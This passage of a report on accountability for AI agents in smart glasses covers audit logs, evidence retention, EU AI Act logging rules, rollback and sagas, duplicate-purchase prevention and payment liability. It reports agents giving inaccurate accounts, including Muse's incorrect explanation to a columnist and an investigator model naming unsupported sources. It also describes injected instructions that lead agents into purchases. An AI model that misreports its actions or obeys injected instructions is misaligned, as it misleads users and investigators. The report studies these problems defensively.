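A second, independent record worked much better. The researchers logged the traffic between the harness and the model, along with processes and file changes, in a place the harness couldn't write to. They then checked each record against the other. With rules fixed before the runs began, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. In an earlier set, the comparison flagged 37 of 115 unaltered logs when it used only the exceptions planned in advance. Adding further exceptions, some written after the researchers had seen the logs, reduced this to one.

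These were coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes, so the detection rates may not carry over to glasses. The principle should still apply, and the shop and the card company already keep their own records of a purchase. If the assistant's log omits the filter order, comparing the log with the card statement will reveal the omission. But neither the shop nor the card company can confirm what the camera captured.

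Some actions may leave no second record. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. It protects the events that reach the recorder but can't guarantee that all of them do. The authorisation gate is therefore a good place for the recorder, provided that every external action has to pass through it, because any action that bypasses the gate will also be missing from the log.

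### What a log can reveal about the model's reasons

After a wrong action, investigators should be able to tell from the logs which source the agent said it was using, which is a narrower question than why the model chose the action. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this narrower question in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, using saved runs of agents doing simulated banking tasks from AgentDojo. Before each action, the agents were supposed to list the inputs they relied on, using labels such as "in-3".

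Two language models then read the logs as investigators. In 28 of the 64 cases, they needed a table matching the labels to the original records. Without the table, the right answer was that the source could not be identified. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named a source anyway in 26 of the 28 cases, and 22 of these guesses happened to be correct. With the table, it gave a correct and supported answer in 24. A simple matching program was right in all 64 cases, with and without the table.

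A correct guess is still poor evidence, because an investigator reading the report can't tell it apart from a finding. The study was small and involved no human investigators, but the remedy takes little effort. The log should record which picture a label such as "frame 17" refers to, and software should do the matching where it can.

Even a properly linked source doesn't prove why the agent acted. Yun and colleagues stress that a citation records what the agent stated, which may differ from the actual cause. For example, a model that bought something because of an injected instruction could cite the wearer's request instead.

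*Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that investigators of OpenClaw can often trace a tool call back through the agent's reasoning to the user's request. But OpenClaw doesn't keep the exact context the model received, and its memory and settings may have changed since the action. Because the model's choices are partly random, investigators might not be able to settle on a single explanation even with a complete copy of the inputs.

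In VisionClaw, OpenClaw receives the task in Gemini's words, so OpenClaw's log would probably record Gemini's sentence as the user's request. If Gemini had misread the filter's label, an investigator with only that log would conclude that the user had asked for a PF-80.

### Muse's activity record

Meta says users can see a complete record of Muse's past and planned actions and of the permissions they have approved. Users can also watch Muse work on the web, or ask it what it is doing and what it can access. The record is better evidence than Muse's answers, since Meta has said that Muse gave a columnist an incorrect explanation.

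Linking each action to the permission that allowed it would be particularly useful. Robb would have understood the disclosure at once from an entry such as "sent the pickup address under a permission given when you connected Marketplace".

According to Sheasha, the user's virtual machine is the system of record for everything the user puts into Muse. Users can reset Muse and delete all their Muse data, which presumably includes the activity record. This is good for privacy, but someone in a dispute should save a copy of the record before resetting.

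Meta also says that Muse needs approval for every purchase. Zhao offers a way to test such a claim. Before looking at any records, the tester fixes the policy version, the actions and dates covered, the records needed, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. For Muse, the test could cover all purchases in one month and compare the approvals in Muse's record with the one-time cards Link issued.

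A single Muse purchase without approval would contradict the claim if the approval record was complete. Supporting the claim is harder, because the tester has to match every purchase to an approval and be confident that the list of purchases is complete. If a day's approvals have been lost, the verdict for that day is "undecidable". Zhao illustrates the method with an invented case and hasn't tested it on a real system.

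The strength of an approval as evidence also depends on who records it. In that invented case, an agent's chat window logs that a user confirmed an email, but the company's authorisation server has no matching permission, so the email breaks the company's policy. An approval that Sentinel records outside the agent's compartment is stronger than one the agent records for itself. However, Meta runs both Sentinel and the agent, so an outside check would still need a record from Link, the bank or the shop.

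### Keeping pictures and sound

The saved frame was the decisive evidence in the filter case, but cameras that save such evidence also record other people. The table compares four ways to keep this evidence.

| Evidence | What an investigator can check | What remains uncertain | Effect on people nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recording | The label, the voices and the events before and after | What the wearer understood | Captures everyone within range |
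| Still or short clip | The label the model read, or whose voice said "buy filter" | Anything earlier, such as a sign with an injected instruction | May include a face or voice, though cropping helps |
| Hash of the picture | Whether a picture somebody still has is the one the model received | What the picture showed, if nobody has it | Very small |
| Text description | What the model reported seeing | Whether the report was accurate | Small if it omits names |

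A text description would not expose this error, because the model that misread the label would also write the description. It would record "water filter, PF-80", the log entries would all be consistent, and the wearer would seem to have ordered the wrong part.

Any change to a picture changes its hash, even when the picture looks the same. The phone in VisionClaw compresses each frame before sending it, so a hash of the camera's original wouldn't match what the model received. The device has to calculate the hash from the compressed version.

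A full recording would be excessive for most purchases. In the VisionClaw field study, it would have kept roughly 93,000 frames, while saving one frame per request would have kept 0.6% of them. But one frame won't always be enough. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) warns that the manipulated input behind an incident may exist only briefly. For example, a picture of the product wouldn't show a poster that had influenced the purchase five minutes earlier.

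A reasonable approach is to keep the pictures the model used for an external action, cropped where possible, and the few seconds of sound that contain the wearer's reply. The sound matters because a transcript can't show whether the wearer or a bystander said "buy filter". For a purchase, the assistant could delete the pictures and sound when the return period ends, unless there is a dispute. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) similarly suggests that developers of AI agents could keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period if somebody needs to investigate.

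Deleting a picture needn't break the hash chain. In *aiAuthZ*, each record's hash covers a digest of the content, not the content itself, so the system can erase old content, record the deletion in the chain, and the chain will still pass its checks. Investigators also don't need to see everything that remains. *Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents by default and can disclose individual events, so the shop could see frame 17 without seeing the rest of the wearer's kitchen.

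Bystanders remain in a weak position because they usually don't know that a picture exists. Meta says that if someone doesn't use Muse, it doesn't link their information to any Meta account or store it in a way that lets Meta reasonably identify them. This protects bystanders from being looked up, but it may also make it hard for Meta to find and delete their information if they ask. Not saving the picture protects them more reliably than deleting it on request.

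### Logs that also measure workers

The technician's audit trail shows which valve somebody ordered, and it may also reveal when the technician put the headset on, how long each repair took and how often they rejected the assistant's proposals. The employer has a good reason to keep the order records, but the same trail would let a manager rank technicians by speed.

Using the log in performance reviews could also make it less reliable. A technician who refuses an unnecessary valve is using the confirmation step as intended. If reviews count refusals as delays, technicians will learn to approve whatever the assistant proposes, and their recorded approvals will be little evidence that they thought the actions were necessary.

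An employer can reduce this risk by keeping pictures and timings out of managers' ordinary reports and letting an investigator open only the records for a disputed order. The system should also log who opens those records. These rules are more credible if the workers' representatives can check that log, because otherwise workers have to trust the employer to follow its own policy.

### The EU AI Act's logging duties

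The EU AI Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk. *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 gives the same duty to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can change this minimum. The European Commission's *Article 26* page adds that deployers must inform affected workers and their representatives if they use the system in the workplace.

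None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as certain systems in employment and critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

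Most of the actions in the earlier examples fall outside these rules. Buying a water filter or sending a message through glasses isn't a high-risk use, and somebody who wears them privately isn't a deployer. Ordering a valve at work probably isn't high-risk either, since not every AI system used in the listed sectors counts (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). However, glasses meant to monitor and evaluate technicians' performance probably come under the employment category, so an employer could take on these duties if it used AI to review technicians' performance from its purchase log.

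Glasses that identify strangers by their faces could fall under the rules on remote biometric identification, where the use is lawful at all. Article 12 requires the logs of such systems to record at least when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. The log must therefore include the picture of any matched bystander. A voice check that only confirms the owner's identity doesn't count as remote biometric identification.

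Machinery is regulated separately, which matters for glasses that control equipment. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* explains that the amendment moved machines out of the full high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the machinery rules, including those of Articles 12 and 19. Article 26 isn't on the list, so the employer's own duty to keep logs may not carry over to machinery.

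Where Article 12 does apply, it specifies little about what to record, except for biometric identification. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls aren't enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many failures arise in how people delegate and supervise. On glasses, such logs could miss the exact question the wearer heard and their reply. An employer that wants these in the log should specify them when it buys the devices, because data the device never saved can't be recovered after an accident.

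## Stopping, reversing and compensating for wrong actions

If the glasses order a PF-80 water filter when the wearer needed a PF-30, an audit trail can show the mistake, but the wearer still needs the right filter or a refund. The remedies depend largely on how far the action has progressed.

The wearer can cancel an order before the assistant places it, in which case nothing outside the assistant changes. An undo restores the exact state before an action, such as by moving a deleted email back from the bin. A compensating action is a new action that offsets one that cannot be undone, such as a refund after a payment. Revoking access prevents further actions but does not reverse past ones. Disputing a charge means asking a bank or card company to return the money.

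| Mistake | Cancel in time | Undo | Compensate | Revoke access | Dispute a charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to the wrong person | Yes, until it goes out | No | Ask the recipient to delete it | Stops further emails | No charge |
| Payment for the wrong filter | Yes, until the shop accepts the order | Rarely | Return it for a refund, perhaps less postage | Stops further purchases | Possible, but the wearer approved this one |
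| Home address given to a stranger | Yes, until the message goes out | No | Very little, beyond warning the household | Stops further disclosures by the assistant | No charge |
| Front door unlocked | Only in the seconds before it opens | Not once someone is inside | Lock it and check the house | Stops further unlocking | No charge |

The assistant should describe the remedy accurately. *Task-State Governance* (2026), a design for agents that operate apps on a screen, marks irreversible steps so that the interface doesn't offer to undo them. After sending an email by mistake, an assistant on smart glasses should say "I've asked Anna to delete it, but she has already received it" rather than "I've undone that", so that the wearer knows what they still have to deal with.

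### When an undo restores everything

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration. Somebody must have recorded the earlier state in full. Whoever acted must be able to restore it without another person's help. Nobody outside can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Keeping a backup therefore doesn't make sending an email reversible, because the recipient already has the message.

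Restoring old data can also destroy newer work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's tests, an agent edited a text file, then another writer changed it. Restoring the saved copy erased the other writer's changes. A merging procedure kept those changes when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but did not merge overlapping edits.

Undoing a wrong change to a stock record can introduce a new error if the stock has changed since. Suppose a shelf holds 12 valves, but a technician's glasses misread the label and enter 2. A colleague then takes one valve, so the record falls to 1. Restoring the old value of 12 would be wrong, because only 11 valves are left. A compensating action that adds 10 gives the right number.

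Waghmare and Sufi also classified 536 agent tools by how well a user could recover from their actions, and put 115 in the least recoverable class. The labels are drafts produced with AI help. Sufi reviewed the labels for 148 tools, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions. He agreed with 75 labels and rated 67 tools' actions as harder to reverse than the draft did. This suggests that designers could easily overestimate what they can undo, although the review wasn't an independent check.

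### A trip that fails at the last booking

Recovery is harder when a task has several steps. Suppose a wearer asks for a flight, a hotel and a hire car, and the car booking fails after the other two have succeeded. A single all-or-nothing transaction would have to keep the seat and the room locked until the whole task finished, which no airline or hotel would allow for long.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed sagas for such cases in 1987. A saga splits a long transaction into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, each of which takes effect immediately, and gives each step a compensating step C₁, C₂ and so on. If the step after Tⱼ fails, the system works backwards:

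T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

It goes in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. With invented prices, the trip might look like this:

| Step | Price | Compensating step | Cancellation fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book the flight | £180 | Cancel the flight | £25 |
| Book the hotel | £240 | Cancel the hotel | £40 |
| Book the car | £150 | None, as the booking failed | None |

The assistant cancels the hotel and then the flight. The wearer gets back £355 of the £420, losing £65, and has no trip. If another company has a car for £190, the wearer would do better to pay the extra £40, so the assistant should offer that choice before it cancels anything.

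The order of the bookings matters too. If the car comes with free cancellation, the assistant can book the car first, then the flight and then the hotel. The most the wearer can then lose through a failed booking is £25, because the assistant books the hotel last and so never has to cancel it.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that compensation can also fail. If the hotel's website rejects the cancellation, the wearer may owe £240 for a room they won't use. The assistant therefore has to report which cancellations worked, not just that it has "cancelled the trip".

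### From GoEX to systems that test rollback

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal for undoing the actions of language-model agents. Patil, Zhang and colleagues argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check the action beforehand. Their system therefore lets the agent act first and allows the action to be undone if it is reversible. For actions that cannot be undone, it uses "damage confinement" to limit the harm.

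GoEX looks up each action in a table of known reverse actions. If the table has none, a language model proposes one, and the system records whether it worked. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that the model's first proposal may be wrong. For databases and files, GoEX can use more reliable methods, such as leaving a database change uncommitted until the user accepts it. It could make deleting an email reversible by saving a copy first.

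Damage confinement is a form of least privilege. GoEX chooses which service's credentials to release by looking for the service's name in the user's request, so it might well release Slack's credentials when a request includes "don't use Slack". Patil and colleagues present a design but no measured results, and they acknowledge that an email isn't really reversible.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined. *POLAR* (2026) describes two of the newer rollback systems. SagaLLM (2025) prepares compensating steps while it plans a task and runs them in reverse if something fails. STRATUS (2026) keeps a stack of past actions that a separate agent can revert.

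Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, compared their own system with SagaLLM. RAC logs every tool call. If a call fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative, and if that fails too, compensates for the completed steps. In the hardest test, an agent had to book flights for three people. The researchers made the third booking fail, so the agent had to cancel the other two. RAC succeeded in two of three attempts, SagaLLM in one and ordinary agents in none. When the researchers switched to GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system failed all three attempts.

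Three attempts are far too few to rank the systems, and Perera and colleagues had to repair SagaLLM's code themselves. More worryingly, if RAC can't find a compensating action for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects, which would be wrong for a tool that sends email. Systems can also compensate too much. In a scheduling test without the usual limits, SagaLLM carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensating actions, each of which could incur a fee with real bookings.

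Another approach is to hold back anything irreversible until the whole task is ready. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) has an agent make local changes in a separate copy and put outgoing messages in an outbox. Software checks the task as a whole before releasing either. This can catch an agent that reads a log containing a secret key, summarises the log and posts the summary to colleagues, even though each step looks acceptable by itself. Cordon stopped all 45 risky tasks in the test before they took effect, while versions of existing defences stopped 14. Its median rollback took 4.17 milliseconds, but rollback undoes only local changes, not messages already sent.

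Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, tested the same idea with emails that should never have left because the surrounding task had failed. Each method faced 500 attempts:

| Method | Emails that went out wrongly |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation alone, as in a saga | 400 |
| Restarting from a saved checkpoint | 200 |
| Atomix, which holds emails until the task is complete | 0 |
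| Atomix, with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

Holding messages back didn't block valid emails, as every method delivered all 500 of them. The last row of the table shows how much the results depend on the label that a developer gives each tool. Atomix was less impressive as a general recovery system. With faults in 30% of tool calls, it completed 57% of customer-service tasks cleanly, compared with 53% for restarting from a checkpoint. With 30 tasks each, that is effectively a tie.

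All of these systems need some sign that a task has gone wrong, such as a failed booking or a policy violation. An order for the wrong water filter gives no such sign because it succeeds and the price is within the limit, so nothing triggers a rollback before the wearer opens the box.

### Holding an action for a few seconds

A short delay before an action lets the wearer catch a mistake without having to answer a question. The glasses could say "Sending 'I'm running late' to Anna Berg in ten seconds" and then send the message unless the wearer cancels. Google's standard controls for audio glasses include a swipe to dismiss, which would suit cancelling because it is quick and differs from the tap used to confirm.

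An action that is announced and then delayed goes ahead if the wearer says nothing, whereas an action that needs confirmation should not. A delay therefore suits messages and other actions where a mistake does little harm. It is too weak a safeguard for purchases, because a wearer who didn't hear the announcement would be charged.

Ten-second delays add up to five minutes a day for someone who sends 30 messages, but the wearer can do other things in the meantime. The announcements are probably the greater burden, since a wearer who hears 30 of them a day will soon stop listening. Delaying the unlocking of a door, however, makes the visitor wait outside, and a courier may leave.

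The system also has to hold the message somewhere the cancellation can reach. If the message waits on a server and the connection drops, the wearer's swipe to cancel never arrives and the message goes out. A phone in the wearer's pocket is a better place. In either case, the glasses should report "cancelled" only after the component holding the message has confirmed the cancellation.

### Preventing a second purchase after a dropped connection

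As in the VisionClaw example, a dropped connection can leave it unclear whether an order went through. If the assistant tries again, it may buy a second filter, and if it gives up, the wearer may get none.

A request identifier solves this if the shop supports it:

1. Before the first attempt, the authorisation gate gives the order an identifier, such as 7Q4, and saves it.
2. The shop accepts the order and stores 7Q4 with the result, but the connection drops before the reply arrives.
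3. The gate sends the same order again, still with 7Q4.
4. The shop finds 7Q4 in its records and returns the original result without creating a second order.

*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a server carries out an action but its reply is lost. Agents that simply retried duplicated the action in 53.33% of trials. Adding identifiers reduced this only to 45.42%, because just three of the twelve test tasks used servers that checked them. In the two payment tasks, where the servers checked identifiers, correct recovery rose from 40% to 100% for a subscription and from 65% to 100% for a bank transfer. The main study used small models, but the benefit should carry over to larger ones because it comes from the server.

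The model must not create the identifier that lets a shop recognise a repeated request. An agent restored after a crash may issue a new identifier, and the shop then won't recognise the repeat. This happened in all ten trials in *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

If the shop doesn't support identifiers, the assistant should look for the order in the wearer's account before trying again, and ask the wearer if it still can't tell whether the order went through. This check may take a minute, while identifiers add no noticeable delay.

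An identifier also doesn't prevent a duplicate order when a wearer hears no answer and repeats the command, since the gate would treat the repeat as a new order. The gate could compare it with recent orders and prompt the wearer, "You ordered the same filter two minutes ago. Do you want another?" One extra question seems reasonable if it avoids an unwanted second filter.

### Losing a pair of glasses

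Suppose a wearer leaves a pair of glasses on a train. Whoever finds them may be able to give commands, but the accounts, permissions and running tasks are mostly on other machines, so disabling the glasses isn't enough. From a phone or computer, the wearer should:

1. Pause the assistant's tasks in the cloud. Mint reports that Muse can continue with a plan after the user closes the app, so a task that the finder started could keep running after the glasses go offline.
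2. End the glasses' session and unpair them from the phone, so that they can't send new requests.
3. Revoke the tokens that the glasses use for mail, shopping and other services. This includes refresh tokens, which software uses to obtain new access tokens. An access token that is already in use may still work until it expires.
4. Cancel the standing permissions and open payment mandates that the glasses can use, starting with payments and door locks.
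5. Tell the bank, and the employer if the glasses can reach work systems.
6. Review everything the assistant has done since the loss before letting any task continue.

Pausing the assistant comes before revoking its access, because revoking access can leave a task half finished. If the assistant has booked the flight and hotel but not the car, and then loses access to the hotel account, it can no longer cancel the room. A service could avoid this by letting the assistant cancel existing bookings but not make new ones.

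After cutting off access, the wearer has to spend time reconnecting services and setting up permissions again. This is much less work if each device has its own session and tokens, because the wearer can then cut off the glasses without losing the assistant on a watch.

### Payments that nobody authorised

If someone finds lost glasses and buys something with them, the wearer hasn't authorised the payment, and the law limits how much the wearer can lose. In the US, the limit for transfers from a bank account depends on how soon the consumer reports the loss of a card or other means of access, which would probably include glasses that can make payments. A consumer who tells the bank within two business days of learning of the loss is liable for at most $50. After that, the limit is $500. If the consumer doesn't report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the bank sending the statement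 that shows it, there is no limit for transfers made after the 60 days. For credit cards, the limit is $50.

Suppose the wearer notices on Monday that the glasses are gone, and the finder spends $30 that day and $700 on Friday. If the wearer tells the bank on Tuesday, they lose $30 at most. If they wait until the following Monday, they could lose $500.

In the EU, PSD2 normally requires the bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The payer generally loses at most €50 from payments made before they report the problem, and nothing from later ones. A grossly negligent payer can lose the full amount, but if the bank didn't require strong customer authentication, the payer bears no loss unless they acted fraudulently. Banks therefore have a good reason not to accept a spoken "yes" as the only check. A bank's record that somebody used the glasses doesn't automatically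 prove that the payer authorised the payment.

### Mistakes by an authorised agent

The protections are weaker when the wearer has allowed the agent to pay and it buys the wrong thing. Under US guidance on electronic transfers, a consumer who gives their card to another person, such as a relative or colleague, is fully liable if that person spends more than agreed, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. It is unsettled whether the same applies to software, because the rule refers to a person. If it does, a wearer whose agent ignores a spending limit may have no claim against the bank.

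Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which nearly every US state has adopted, protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent, such as a shop's ordering system. The individual can avoid being bound by the transaction if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. They must also report the mistake promptly, take reasonable steps to return the goods, and not have benefited from them.

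This rule does not clearly cover the filter order, because section 10 refers to errors by an individual and it was the wearer's assistant that misread the label. The shop also probably offered a chance to correct the order, but on a checkout page that only the assistant saw. A court might treat the assistant's mistake as the wearer's, or decide that a page the wearer never saw was no real chance to correct the order, but nobody can rely on either outcome. Section 14 of the same Act allows electronic agents to form a contract even if no human reviewed it.

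EU law offers a more practical solution for goods. A consumer who buys at a distance can generally withdraw within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, so nobody has to establish whether the wearer, the camera or the model was at fault. The shop refunds the price and the standard delivery charge, and the consumer usually pays for the return. Since June 2026, online shops have had to provide a withdrawal function on their websites, which an assistant could use. But the right doesn't cover passenger transport, or hotel rooms and hire cars for specific dates, so it wouldn't help with the failed trip. The US has no general federal right to return an online purchase.

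PSD2 also allows payers a refund of a payment they did authorise if the shop initiated it, the authorisation gave no exact amount, and the charge was more than the payer could reasonably have expected. An open mandate meets the second condition, but a wearer who set a limit of $200 would struggle to argue that a charge of $199 was unexpected.

A payment caused by an injected instruction falls between theft and mistake. If the agent follows an instruction on a poster and pays a criminal without asking the wearer, the wearer can argue that they never consented. If the agent asks and the wearer approves a false description, the payment looks authorised, and the wearer's position is much worse. It isn't clear how courts would treat either case.

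Private protection fills part of the gap. According to Mint, Muse is the first AI agent that Link's purchase protection covers, with benefits for lost or damaged items, eligible price drops and returns. The returns cover might help with the wrong filter, depending on its terms. But these benefits mostly concern the goods and their price, so they don't obviously cover an agent that exceeds its instructions, and they can't help somebody whose address has gone to a stranger. A company confident in its agent could promise to refund any purchase that its own records show was outside the user's instructions.

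### Whether easy reversal justifies fewer confirmations

If an action is easy to reverse, a designer may reasonably want the assistant to act first and let the wearer correct it later. This is the case that Patil and colleagues make for GoEX, and it fits the earlier rule for when to ask, which counts only losses that nobody can recover. But the wearer has to notice the mistake in time. If r is the chance that they notice and reverse it, V the loss if they don't, and k the cost of reversing it, the average loss from a wrong action is

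(1 − r) × V + r × k

If an assistant buys a useless £30 item, seven wearers in ten would send it back (r = 0.7), and doing so takes £4 worth of their time (k = £4), the average loss is £9 + £2.80 = £11.80, even though returns are free. If the wearer can cancel with one tap on their phone before the shop dispatches the item, r might be 0.95 and k £0.50, and the average loss falls to about £2. These numbers are invented, but they suggest that making mistakes easy to notice and correct matters more than a generous returns policy.

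Backups may also do little to reduce the number of approval requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied an approval policy to recorded runs of agents doing tasks such as office work and customer service. In 1,209 harmless runs, the policy would have required approval 1,904 times, and saving a copy of private files before a change removed only one of these requests. It removed 14 requests from runs in which an attacker had planted instructions, where asking the user might have been useful. The test covered only additions to files, so backups of other data could remove more requests.

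The argument fails completely for disclosures such as that of Robb's address, because nobody can take them back. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires the policy to explicitly authorise any action that cannot be compensated for.

Reversing an action may not undo the harm to people other than the wearer. Suppose the assistant moves a meeting to the wrong day and the wearer moves it back an hour later. The calendar is correct again, but a colleague may already have bought a non-refundable train ticket. The wearer loses nothing and would probably call the action reversible. The assistant should have asked the wearer before moving the meeting, and perhaps the colleague as well.
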